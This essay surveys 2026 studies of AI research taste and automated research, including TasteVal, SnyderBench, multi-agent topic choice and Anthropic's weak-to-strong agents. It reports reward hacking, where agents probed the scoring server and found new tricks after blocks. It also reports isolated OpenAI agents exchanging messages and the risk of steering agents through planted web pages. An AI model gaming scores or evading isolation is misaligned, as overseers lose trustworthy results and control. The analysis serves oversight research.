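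Giving a model more time to think may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though chance could explain the gain. It also often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. An overseer could compare those notes with what happened.

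### How much of this is optimising a metric

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a researcher optimises a metric, which is only a small part of research. Its problems nearly fit Simon's definition of a well-structured problem. Somebody else has chosen the goal, a script can test any solution, and the researcher gets a score within minutes.

The models' submissions give this objection some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions by whether they adjusted a known recipe, combined published components, modified a component or contained an invented one. None of the 540 counted as containing an invented component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress to "shallow and moderate optimization" and warn that it may slow if further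 gains require new ideas.

However, the human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20 percent adjusted a known recipe, 72 percent combined published components and 8 percent modified a published component. The problems may not need inventions, or Fable 5.0 may have applied a standard that very little research meets. Either way, the lack of inventions does not distinguish the models from the human experts.

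In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the data used to check progress for four of the problems. They told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring function, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with people in the same position.

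Without a score to follow, a researcher must decide what to measure, which is a small part of choosing the problem. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the scoring function and about nine times without it. That gap would probably have changed more if deciding what to measure depended on a very different ability, but two models and four problems are too few to rule that out.

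The objection is therefore right about the choice of problem but goes too far if it means that TasteVal requires no judgment. Nobody can try every selection of web text in 40 hours, and a researcher who picks uninformative experiments will run out of time. Much of AI research also consists of trying to improve a number that somebody else chose. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal leaves out "picking problems worth solving".

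That omission also made the models easy to check, because the script needed only the finished submission, not the researcher's reasons for trying anything. To catch cheating, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor read the full record of every run, then checked by hand whatever it flagged. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models. The auditor may still have missed some, since they checked only the cases it flagged.

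### Asking models for the question as well

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe TasteVal's trend as growth in AI's ability to direct its own research. That description overstates the trend, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose all of TasteVal's eight problems. In their own test, SnyderBench, Hall and Myers let the models choose.

They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal had to combine an important question with a credible way of answering it. Each model wrote 15 proposals, and more than 260 in total were usable. The models received summaries of 22 papers as examples of good taste. The papers were by the political economist James Snyder, Hall's doctoral adviser and frequent co-author.

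The graders were AI models and doctoral candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without being told which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, separately, which proposal would teach more about something important in American politics, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

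Older models usually suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. But states that adopt postal voting, for example, may already have keener voters, so higher turnout there is weak evidence that postal voting raises turnout. A better design uses a natural experiment, in which circumstances expose some people or places to a policy but not other, similar ones. If a law introduced postal voting only in towns with fewer than 5,000 people, a researcher could compare towns just below the limit with towns just above it. Models released in 2026 looked for natural experiments like this.

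The graders preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. From January 2026, almost every new model beat Snyder on design. In *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra highest, at 93 percent. Anthropic's latest models also beat Snyder on design, but by smaller margins.

The results for the questions were very different. According to 杨, no model released before 2026 won more than half of its comparisons, and no OpenAI model of any date did. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some much weaker models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder.

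Even that success is uncertain. If all 19 models chose questions as good as Snyder's, there would still be about a 38 percent chance that at least one would look significantly better by the usual 5 percent standard. The chance is smaller if most of the models are worse, as they seem to be, but Fable 5.2, a later version, did not repeat the result. Each model also had only about 14 usable proposals. If each proposal simply won or lost, a score of 50 percent would have a margin of error of 26 points, so the ranking of individual models on their questions is much less reliable than the overall pattern.

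### Why Snyder was harder to beat on questions

Some of the gap between design and question probably comes from the choice of Snyder's highly cited papers as the benchmark. Such papers usually ask questions that many other researchers cared about, so Hall and Myers were comparing ordinary AI proposals with some of the most successful questions of a long career. High citation counts are a weaker sign of good design. Many of the papers were also decades old, and political scientists have since become more demanding about evidence of cause and effect, so the models could learn from later standards. A good political scientist working today might also do better than Snyder's papers on design and worse on the question.

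Also, nobody had carried out the models' designs. Snyder had found the data and completed his studies, while a model could propose a comparison that the available records would not support. In the earlier experiments on AI-written ideas, reviewers lowered their marks sharply once the ideas were carried out. Some of the winning designs might also get lower marks if someone tried them.

The models may also have chosen less important questions to get a clean design. A law with a population limit creates a natural experiment for studying postal voting in small towns, but nobody can find one for most large questions about democracy. A model that starts with the cleanest natural experiment will often end up with a narrow question. This could explain why GPT-6.2 Astra came first on design but fell behind weaker models on its choice of question. If so, it may have a poor sense of priorities, or it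 may only have read the request for a credible design too strictly.

Hall and Myers could test this by asking the same models to choose the most important question first and then design a study. If the questions improved, the models already had the ability to choose better ones but were not using it. Overseers should mark the question separately from the design, as Hall and Myers did, because a single overall mark could lead them to approve an excellent design for a question that hardly matters.

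### A missing ability or an unsettled target

Hall and Myers offer two explanations for the poor results on questions. Models may not yet have learned what makes political science research important. Or question quality may be too vague for anyone to learn, since the human graders did not consistently agree about it. They also suggest that a question's worth could be what the economist Alex Imas might call a relational good, something people value because a person made it.

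A relational good fits awkwardly with a blind test, because graders can't prefer a question for being written by a person unless they can tell that it was. They may have been able to tell, since reviewers in the *IdeaTaste* study recognised 86 percent of AI proposals. But Hall and Myers would need to ask their graders to guess the source before a relational good could count as an explanation.

Disagreement among the graders is a stronger argument, but it leaves something unexplained. If their judgments had been pure guesswork, the models would have won about half of the comparisons. Instead, most of them lost. Suppose each grader prefers Snyder's question 65 percent of the time, but any two graders differ at random about which of his questions those are. They will agree in

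0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5 percent

of cases. That is exactly the agreement one would expect by chance from two people with this preference, so a statistic that corrects for chance would put their agreement at zero. Yet the models would still lose by 65 to 35.

So the graders could all prefer Snyder's questions overall while disagreeing about almost every pair. That preference might reflect the questions' real importance, or a shared dislike of something in how models phrase questions. Most of the consistency may also have come from the AI graders. Whatever its source, a shared preference can show that one group of questions is better received than another, but it would be of little help to an overseer who has to approve or reject a single proposal.

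Initial disagreement also doesn't prove that there is nothing to learn. The researchers who scored AI safety proposals for Baig and colleagues seemed to disagree almost at random too, until they had talked with each other and the team counted only their confident judgments. They were judging whole proposals, though, so some of their agreement may have been about study design rather than the choice of question. SnyderBench's graders were also still in training, and Hall and Myers had picked people who did not know Snyder's work well. That helped keep the comparison blind, but it may have left the graders less able to judge what a study would add to the field.

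Two additions would make SnyderBench much more informative. First, the graders could compare Snyder's most cited papers with his rarely cited ones. If they could not tell the two groups apart by the worth of their questions, their marks would be a poor target for any model. Second, other political scientists could write proposals under the same conditions as the models. If they lost to Snyder as often as the models did, the test would show only that he is very good at choosing questions.

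The models' questions are probably less appealing than Snyder's, since most of the models lost. We don't know whether they are worse than an ordinary political scientist's. The graders' disagreement makes it hard to train a model on judgments about single questions, but it doesn't show that all questions are equally good.

### Whether the abilities come apart

After the art student study, psychologists asked whether tests of problem finding agreed more with one another than with tests of anything else. Nobody has yet tested AI models on enough measures to apply that standard properly. SnyderBench still provides the most direct evidence that designing a study and choosing its question are different abilities, because the same graders judged both in the same proposals. If one general research ability lay behind both, the models that designed the best studies should usually have asked the best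 questions, but GPT-6.2 Astra was a clear exception.

The tests of small AI experiments in *rTaste* point in a similar direction. Reviewing models recommended larger follow-ups more often for experiments by Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 than for those by the OpenAI models, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed more of the non-obvious experiments. Fable 5.1 was also the only model to beat Snyder on questions. But these are two results for a single model, and both depend partly or wholly on AI judges, so they are only weak evidence that some models are consistently better at finding questions that seem worth pursuing.

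In *IdeaTaste*, agents matched the broad directions of human research well but fell far behind on the concrete approaches. This appears to contradict SnyderBench, but a broad direction is much less specific than the question in a SnyderBench proposal. The specific problems in *IdeaTaste* are a closer comparison, and the agents did badly on those too. The tests also measure different things, because *IdeaTaste* rewarded only resemblance to human work, while SnyderBench's graders could reward a design that Snyder would never have used.

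The real division may instead be between work that is easy to check and work that is not. In an online discussion of their own test, Baig and colleagues separate taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. They doubt that training on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over easily to others, because if it did, models would already be much stronger. This division fits TasteVal, where every result had a score and progress was fast. It fits SnyderBench less well, because models improved greatly there even though nobody could quickly verify the designs. But models might learn from written standards even where they can't check the result, and textbooks explain in detail what makes a comparison convincing. There is much less agreed guidance on what makes a question important.

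How fast research taste improves affects forecasts of AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of the model's scenarios, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the one before. With TasteVal's trend, the share of simulations that reached this scenario rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, including the choice of problem, improve as fast as the design of experiments. SnyderBench's results are a reason to doubt this, since models overtook Snyder on designing studies in early 2026, but most had not overtaken him on choosing questions by November.

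## When many AI agents choose topics at the same time

TasteVal and SnyderBench score each model's work separately, but a laboratory may run hundreds of agents at once. Suppose twenty agents at the health institute each propose to study how gut bacteria exchange resistance genes. Every proposal may be sound, and a reviewer who reads them one by one could approve them all. The institute's research agenda (the problems it works on and the resources it gives to each) would then contain only that topic, with no resources for flu or malaria.

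### Why good choices can add up badly

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained how researchers can all choose the same method even when everyone reasons well. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either by taking X-ray photographs or by building models through guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance, so everyone uses X-rays, and in Kitcher's example the problem remains unsolved.

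His model is easy to apply to the institute. Suppose twenty agents want to know why a malaria drug fails in some patients. They can look for resistance in the parasites, or for patients whose bodies break the drug down too quickly. Like Kitcher, assume that at most one approach will give the answer. With n agents working on it, the chance of success is

0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.2n)) for parasites, and 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.2n)) for patients.

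The chance can't exceed 50 percent with parasites or 30 percent with patients, however many agents join, and each extra agent closes about 18 percent of the remaining gap to the limit. An agent working alone would have a 9.1 percent chance with parasites and a 5.4 percent chance with patients, so an agent that ignores the others will choose parasites.

| How the agents choose | On parasites | On patients | Chance that someone finds the answer |
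|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the better approach | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 14 | 6 | 68% |
| An overseer divides them | 11 | 9 | 70% |

The prize-seekers do well because Kitcher assumed that everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win. If all twenty agents study parasites, each has a 2.5 percent chance of the prize. An agent that switched to studying patients would have a 5.4 percent chance, so agents switch until nobody can gain by moving. The group ends up close to the best division, even though each agent is only trying to win the prize.

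Dividing the work pays only if there are enough workers. With three agents or fewer, the institute should put them all on parasites.

Ambition can also fail when an approach needs many workers before it achieves anything. Kitcher gives a second formula for this case. With suitable numbers, the chance of success with n agents is p × (3n² − n³/4)/64 for up to eight agents, and p for any larger number, where p is again 0.5 or 0.3. An agent that leaves the parasite group by itself cuts its chance of the prize from 2.5 to 1.3 percent, so everyone stays. If four agents leave together, each has a 3.8 percent chance. Others then have reason to join them, and the agents settle into groups of 13 and 7, which raises the chance of an answer from 50 to 79 percent. Kitcher concluded that a field can benefit from laboratory directors who can move several people at once.

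Science already has a prize of this kind, since credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains this rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes for society's benefit. The rule suits discoveries that have little value when made a second time. A researcher who joins a crowded programme competes with many others to be first, which makes a neglected programme more attractive.

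Both models assume that researchers know how many colleagues are working on each approach and how likely it is to succeed. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weaker assumptions lead to very different behaviour. In a summary of the project, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg says the models therefore can't support the claim that the priority rule produces the best division of work.

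Human fields also get variety from stubborn people. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, and Kitcher thinks his persistence was good for geology. Twenty copies of one model may not include any that would persist like this. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that copied agents can reproduce the same systematic errors.

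### Agents that pick the same projects

*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports an experiment in which Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped as much as if they had been spread evenly across some 60 projects. A weighted random draw raised that figure to about 890. If 60 means that any two agents have a 1 in 60 chance of choosing the same project, about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents would match, compared with about 8 after the draw.

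For the draw, an agent divides its field into five to ten options, lists two or three example projects under each, and weights the options by how promising the examples are. It then runs a short program to pick one at random, because models are bad at choosing randomly without one. It repeats the process inside the chosen option until it reaches a single question. Most of the increase in spread came from the random draw. Agents that listed their options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

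Averroes Labs could not measure how much value is lost when the draw sends an agent to a weaker project. As an illustration, suppose three projects are worth 10, 8 and 6, and repeating one adds nothing. Three agents that all choose the most valuable project produce 10. If each draws a project at random, with probability proportional to its value, they produce 17.1 on average. A single agent that draws this way can expect only 8.3 instead of 10. An overseer who can see all three agents would give each a different project and get 24. The draw is therefore most useful where agents can't see one another's choices and nobody coordinates them.

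Averroes Labs then wrote a letter recommending the method to AI agents and put links to it in the search results of about 5,300 agents looking for a research direction. A title that answered the agents' own question raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Advice worked better than orders, and agents reviewing literature mostly ignored the letter. The method is harmless, but someone with worse intentions might use another web page to push many agents toward a topic, and each proposal could still look like the agent's own idea.

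### Staying close to the starting papers

Agents may also crowd together because they stay close to what they have just read. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for new ideas. They collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology, using five models and five ways of organising the work. They always instructed the agents to be novel, and in one version told them to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before".

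Tang and Yang measured variety with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point the same way. Within a research area, the average distance was 0.554 between AI ideas and 0.599 between human papers. Comparing ideas from different models raised the AI figure only to 0.570, about a third of the way to the human one. An institute would therefore gain only a little variety by using several companies' models.

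The AI's ideas were also closer to the starting papers than later human papers citing them were, with a distance of 0.322 compared with 0.410. Part of this gap may exist because a person can cite a paper for its method while studying something else. Models' similar wording could also make their ideas look more alike than they are.

Tang and Yang also found that the agents mostly kept the research problem and changed the methods. They had a model separate each idea into a research question and its methods. Only 10.5 percent of the ideas had a question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 percent had a new method. Four of the five models were small open ones, and all five are well behind the best models of late 2026. But GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five, produced the least varied ideas, so more capable models may not produce more variety.

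### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

The broadest test of agents working as a research community comes from Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents ran the experiments, wrote 936 studies (mostly about small language models) and reviewed one another's work.

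The agents were good at checking results. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected one of their own claims before publishing it. Only 22.6 percent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were willing to publish failures. One laboratory's journal handled 1,408 reviews for about $53.

The checks worked much better when reviewers could run code. Reviewers that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When an editor turned criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the main conclusion, but no similar program can test whether a topic was worth choosing.

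Ahmad and colleagues compared the novelty of the agents' studies with that of human research in two ways. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored about 2 points higher for rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The researchers also compared 125 agent studies with 166 conference papers on continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a way of measuring one, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies.

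The conference comparison exaggerates the difference, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody selected the agents' studies that way. The small gap in the blind ratings is probably closer to the difference between ordinary agent and human work, though those ratings came from two models. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents still needed human guidance.

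The agents also built little on one another's work, since their chains of citations were no longer than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that saw one another's scores crowded around an early leader. Kitcher's prize-seekers did nearly the reverse, spreading out because they knew how many rivals each approach had. Agents that see only who is ahead don't learn where another worker would help most. An overseer who wants variety might therefore show agents how many others are working on each topic and hide the scores.

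### Telling agents to keep their own taste

Du and Chung tried to preserve variety through instructions to the agents in a system called Station (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026). They took the main questions of three published papers, hid the findings, and let six agents choose how to investigate each question. Every 50 rounds, each agent had to review its work using one of eleven prompts. The prompt on research taste included an instruction to adopt a guiding belief suited to the field and keep it after the next failed experiment, as Geoffrey Hinton had kept working on neural networks for years before they became popular.

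Another agent acted as Supervisor. It approved each agent's proposal, then kept the agent from giving up early by making it stay with that direction for at least 60 rounds. The Supervisor could read everyone's papers and experiments, but its instructions forbade it to suggest topics and told it to approve most proposals, so it hardly checked what the agents chose.

Station's agents rediscovered 62.7 percent of the hidden findings, while the other systems found between 14 and 21 percent. On one question, removing both the Supervisor and the reviews cut the figure from 75.8 to 57.9 percent. Du and Chung did not test the prompt on taste separately, so nobody knows whether it helped. It may not have produced distinct tastes, because GPT-5.5 wrote the reviews that advised all six agents on how to be different, whatever model each agent normally used.

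A scientist who worked on an original paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings. Three-quarters scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they pursued minor details. The scientist may have favoured the paper's own approach, but Du and Chung also saw agents drift toward questions that were easy to measure. Making agents persist with such questions doesn't help much.

An agent that persists can also get stuck. Papailiopoulos (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same agent often got stuck among similar solutions, and more computing did not help. Restarting several copies with the same files but a blank conversation, then continuing from the best one, improved results by 66 percent over a single run. But this method requires knowing which copy is best, and the tasks in the study had scores to show that.

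### Overseeing the whole agenda

The overseer of a research agenda has to judge what each proposal adds to the others, as well as whether it is good enough on its own. The kind of distance that Tang and Yang measured could flag likely duplicates, although two proposals can describe the same idea in different words. Some duplication is useful, because a second agent can catch the first one's mistakes. It is less useful when both agents are copies of the same model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

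Neglected areas are harder to see because nobody has written a proposal about them. The overseer needs a map of the field that doesn't come from the agents. Garg made a partial one in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* by sorting the projects of four training programmes by theme. This shows what people are already working on, so it can miss whatever the whole field has overlooked. The health institute could instead compare its agenda with a list of diseases ranked by the harm they do. Even then, somebody has to judge which gaps matter, and when the Royal Society asked chemists for neglected subjects in 1945, Polanyi found their list trivial.

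An overseer also cannot see how risk is spread across projects by reading any single proposal. Suppose the institute approves ten projects, each with a 30 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same genome database, which has a 50 percent chance of being accurate enough. If it is, each project has a 60 percent chance of success. If it is not, all ten fail. Each project's overall chance is still 30 percent, and the institute can still expect three successes on average, but the chance of at least one success falls to 50 percent. An overseer could find this weakness by listing what each project depends on and looking for items that recur.

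More variety isn't always better, however. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best way to search. Kitcher's model gives the same result in some cases, such as the institute with only three agents. An overseer who rewarded proposals for being different from one another could encourage odd topics that everyone had good reason to avoid.

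Looking at the whole agenda can also reveal steering. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to results nobody wants. Suppose agents make 100 choices between two equally promising topics and pick the one needing more computing power 60 times. Chance alone would produce 60 or more such picks only about 3 percent of the time. The overseer can't assume that the agents chose independently. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during security tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

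*A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that the human overseer act like a research funder. The person would issue calls for proposals instead of assigning tasks, and agents would compete for grants and review one another. The institute could set aside a third of its computing for malaria, so that research on gut bacteria couldn't use all of it. This requires less expertise than judging every proposal. But a person would again make the largest choice, which diseases to study, and the agents would choose only which problems to pursue within those diseases.

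## Anthropic and OpenAI: what AI researchers were allowed to decide in 2026

In 2026, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI chose the research questions, and AI agents had more and more freedom in how to answer them. In an experiment published that April, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 unusual freedom to work on an open problem in AI safety for five days.

### Nine agents and one score

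The problem was how a weak AI model can train a stronger one. People may eventually have to train systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can study this now by using a weak model in place of the people. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a small open model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. The teacher predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and the student learned from these predictions, including the wrong ones.

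The gap is the difference between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct answers instead. Wen and colleagues scored each training method by the share of that gap it recovered:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student could reach 80 percent with correct answers. A method that gets the student to 75 percent using only the teacher's guesses recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 75 percent of the gap.

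Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. The agents recovered 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. In the example, the student would be 64.6 percent accurate with the researchers' result and 79.4 percent accurate with the agents'. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the agents could invent new methods, while the researchers were adjusting existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their answers to the test.

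People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the score. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that inspect a model's inner workings, or giving some training examples more weight. The agents then came up with hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, shared their findings on a forum and chose what to try next.

Without those vague directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers. But more detailed guidance also made results worse, whether agents had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or started from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed. Wen and colleagues noticed the harm from detailed guidance in development runs and did not test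 it at full scale. If the finding holds, an overseer who insists on approving a detailed proposal before any work begins will have more control but get worse results.

### How the agents gamed the score

The scoring server received the agents' answers but not their methods, and the agents exploited this. One trick was to submit the same answers twice with one changed, so that the higher score revealed the correct answer to that question. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In a task about whether programs were correct, agents simply ran them.

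Nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks, and when the researchers blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten across hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people caught the cheating and disqualified those entries, because they still understood the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues found that checking a method took them far less time than inventing one would have.

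They also tested two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, still twice what the best human-tuned method recovered in coding. The other recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

Finally, Wen and colleagues tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 78 percent of the gap, so the best method may never have been tested this way.

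The method depended on the student having useful preferences between answers before training. It measured how strongly the student favored one answer across several wordings of the same question, and used this to correct the teacher's likely mistakes. On Anthropic's data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect their prompt was too simple, since it made the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. But they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. People had chosen a score on small models as a proxy and asked the agents to raise it, but never asked them for a method that works on large models.

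### When a model's next step beats the researcher's

In a second test, Anthropic studied smaller decisions in real research sessions from January to March 2026. Its researchers had worked with Claude in these sessions on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a step that led the work off course before it recovered. Several models each read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

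Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Neither figure means that the model has better judgment than the researcher, because Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong. Suppose that bad data causes 60 of 100 crashes and a wrong setting causes the other 40. If the researcher always checks the data first and the model always suggests checking the setting, the researcher is right more often. But the model would win every comparison drawn from the 40 crashes where the researcher checked the wrong thing first.

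This is more likely because the judge knows the outcome. A judge who saw only the first half of the session might say checking the data was sensible. One who knows the setting caused the problem will tend to prefer whoever mentioned it, even if that was a lucky guess.

Anthropic acknowledged that this was not a like-for-like comparison. To check whether the judge simply favoured models, it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well. The models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time, so the judge did not always favour models. A milder bias could still have raised both results.

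The two sets of moments allow a rough estimate of how a model would do overall. If a share f of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are good, the model's suggestion will be better in a share

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

of cases. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to 24 percent. The model would win more than half of the time only if at least 68 percent of the researcher's decisions were detours. This is a little harsh on the model, since a suggestion that merely equals a good human choice does not count as better. Still, a researcher who always took the model's advice would probably do worse. The advice is most valuable during a detour, and the researcher doesn't know at the time that it is one.

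The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the moments only as "difficult junctures", so readers would probably take 64 percent as a direct comparison of judgment. The figures are better evidence that newer models beat older ones, because every model faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. They also concern experimental taste, since in each session a person had already decided that the crash or the poor test score was worth investigating.

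### Whether many experiments can replace taste

Based on the success of its nine agents, Anthropic suggested that agents might make up for a lack of taste by trying many ideas, if they can run experiments very cheaply. Wen and colleagues add that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, research may need diversity more than taste.

An agent without taste in research ideas could make up for it by trying more of them. Suppose one in a hundred of the agent's ideas succeeds, compared with one in ten for a researcher with good taste. To have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, the agent needs to try about 300 ideas and the researcher about 29. Anthropic paid $22 for an hour of an agent's work, and at that price the agent's 300 attempts may well cost less than the researcher's 29.

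But somebody also has to recognise the successes. Suppose the check passes every good idea and wrongly passes 5 percent of the bad ones. The researcher's 29 ideas will produce about three real successes and one false one. The agent's 300 ideas will also produce about three real successes, but about 15 false ones. Trying more ideas can make up for poorer taste only where the check is very accurate, as it is for a computer-checked proof. The score for Anthropic's agents was accurate enough once people removed the cheats. An agent trying out hundreds of research topics would have no comparable score.

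Anthropic extends the argument to all AI progress, in reply to the objection that choosing problems matters most. It says that big new ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never develops good taste in problems, people could spend nearly all their time on direction while Claude does the rest. If a researcher now spends 5 percent of their time setting direction, they could eventually direct 20 times as much work.

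This is a good argument that AI can speed up research without choosing the problems, but it is less convincing on whether the choice matters little. Rare ideas can account for much of the progress in a field, because years of routine improvements build on them. Choosing problems also becomes harder when the rest of the research takes less effort. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so they must reject more.

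Computing power also limits research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how agents had changed the company's research, says computing power may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. A laboratory that can run only a few large experiments needs someone to choose them well.

Agents must also use the attempts their budget allows. In the two six-day research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, one agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. On another test of AI research, the organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. More persistent agents would fix this, but if an agent has chosen a poor question, persisting with it only uses more computing.

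### How much work people have handed over

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces both goals to October 2025.

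OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. By November the figure was 5.7, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Agents can do most of the work in this way without choosing which problems to study.

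The agents also still needed help. In the six months before the September account, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involved in running models. OpenAI still called people "central to AI development".

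Anthropic rates AI's role in a task on a scale from 0 (no role) to 5 (fully autonomous). It estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Pistillo and colleagues explain that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. The person who makes the request still chooses the problem. If the health institute asked its system to find out why a malaria drug fails in some patients and then mostly left it alone, the system would be leading the work, but the institute would have chosen the question. Anthropic found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

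An average can also obscure where people have stopped deciding. A figure of 26 percent could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that it leads every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the others. In the second case, people might no longer make any detailed decisions in those projects. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report each line of research in which AI leads every task.

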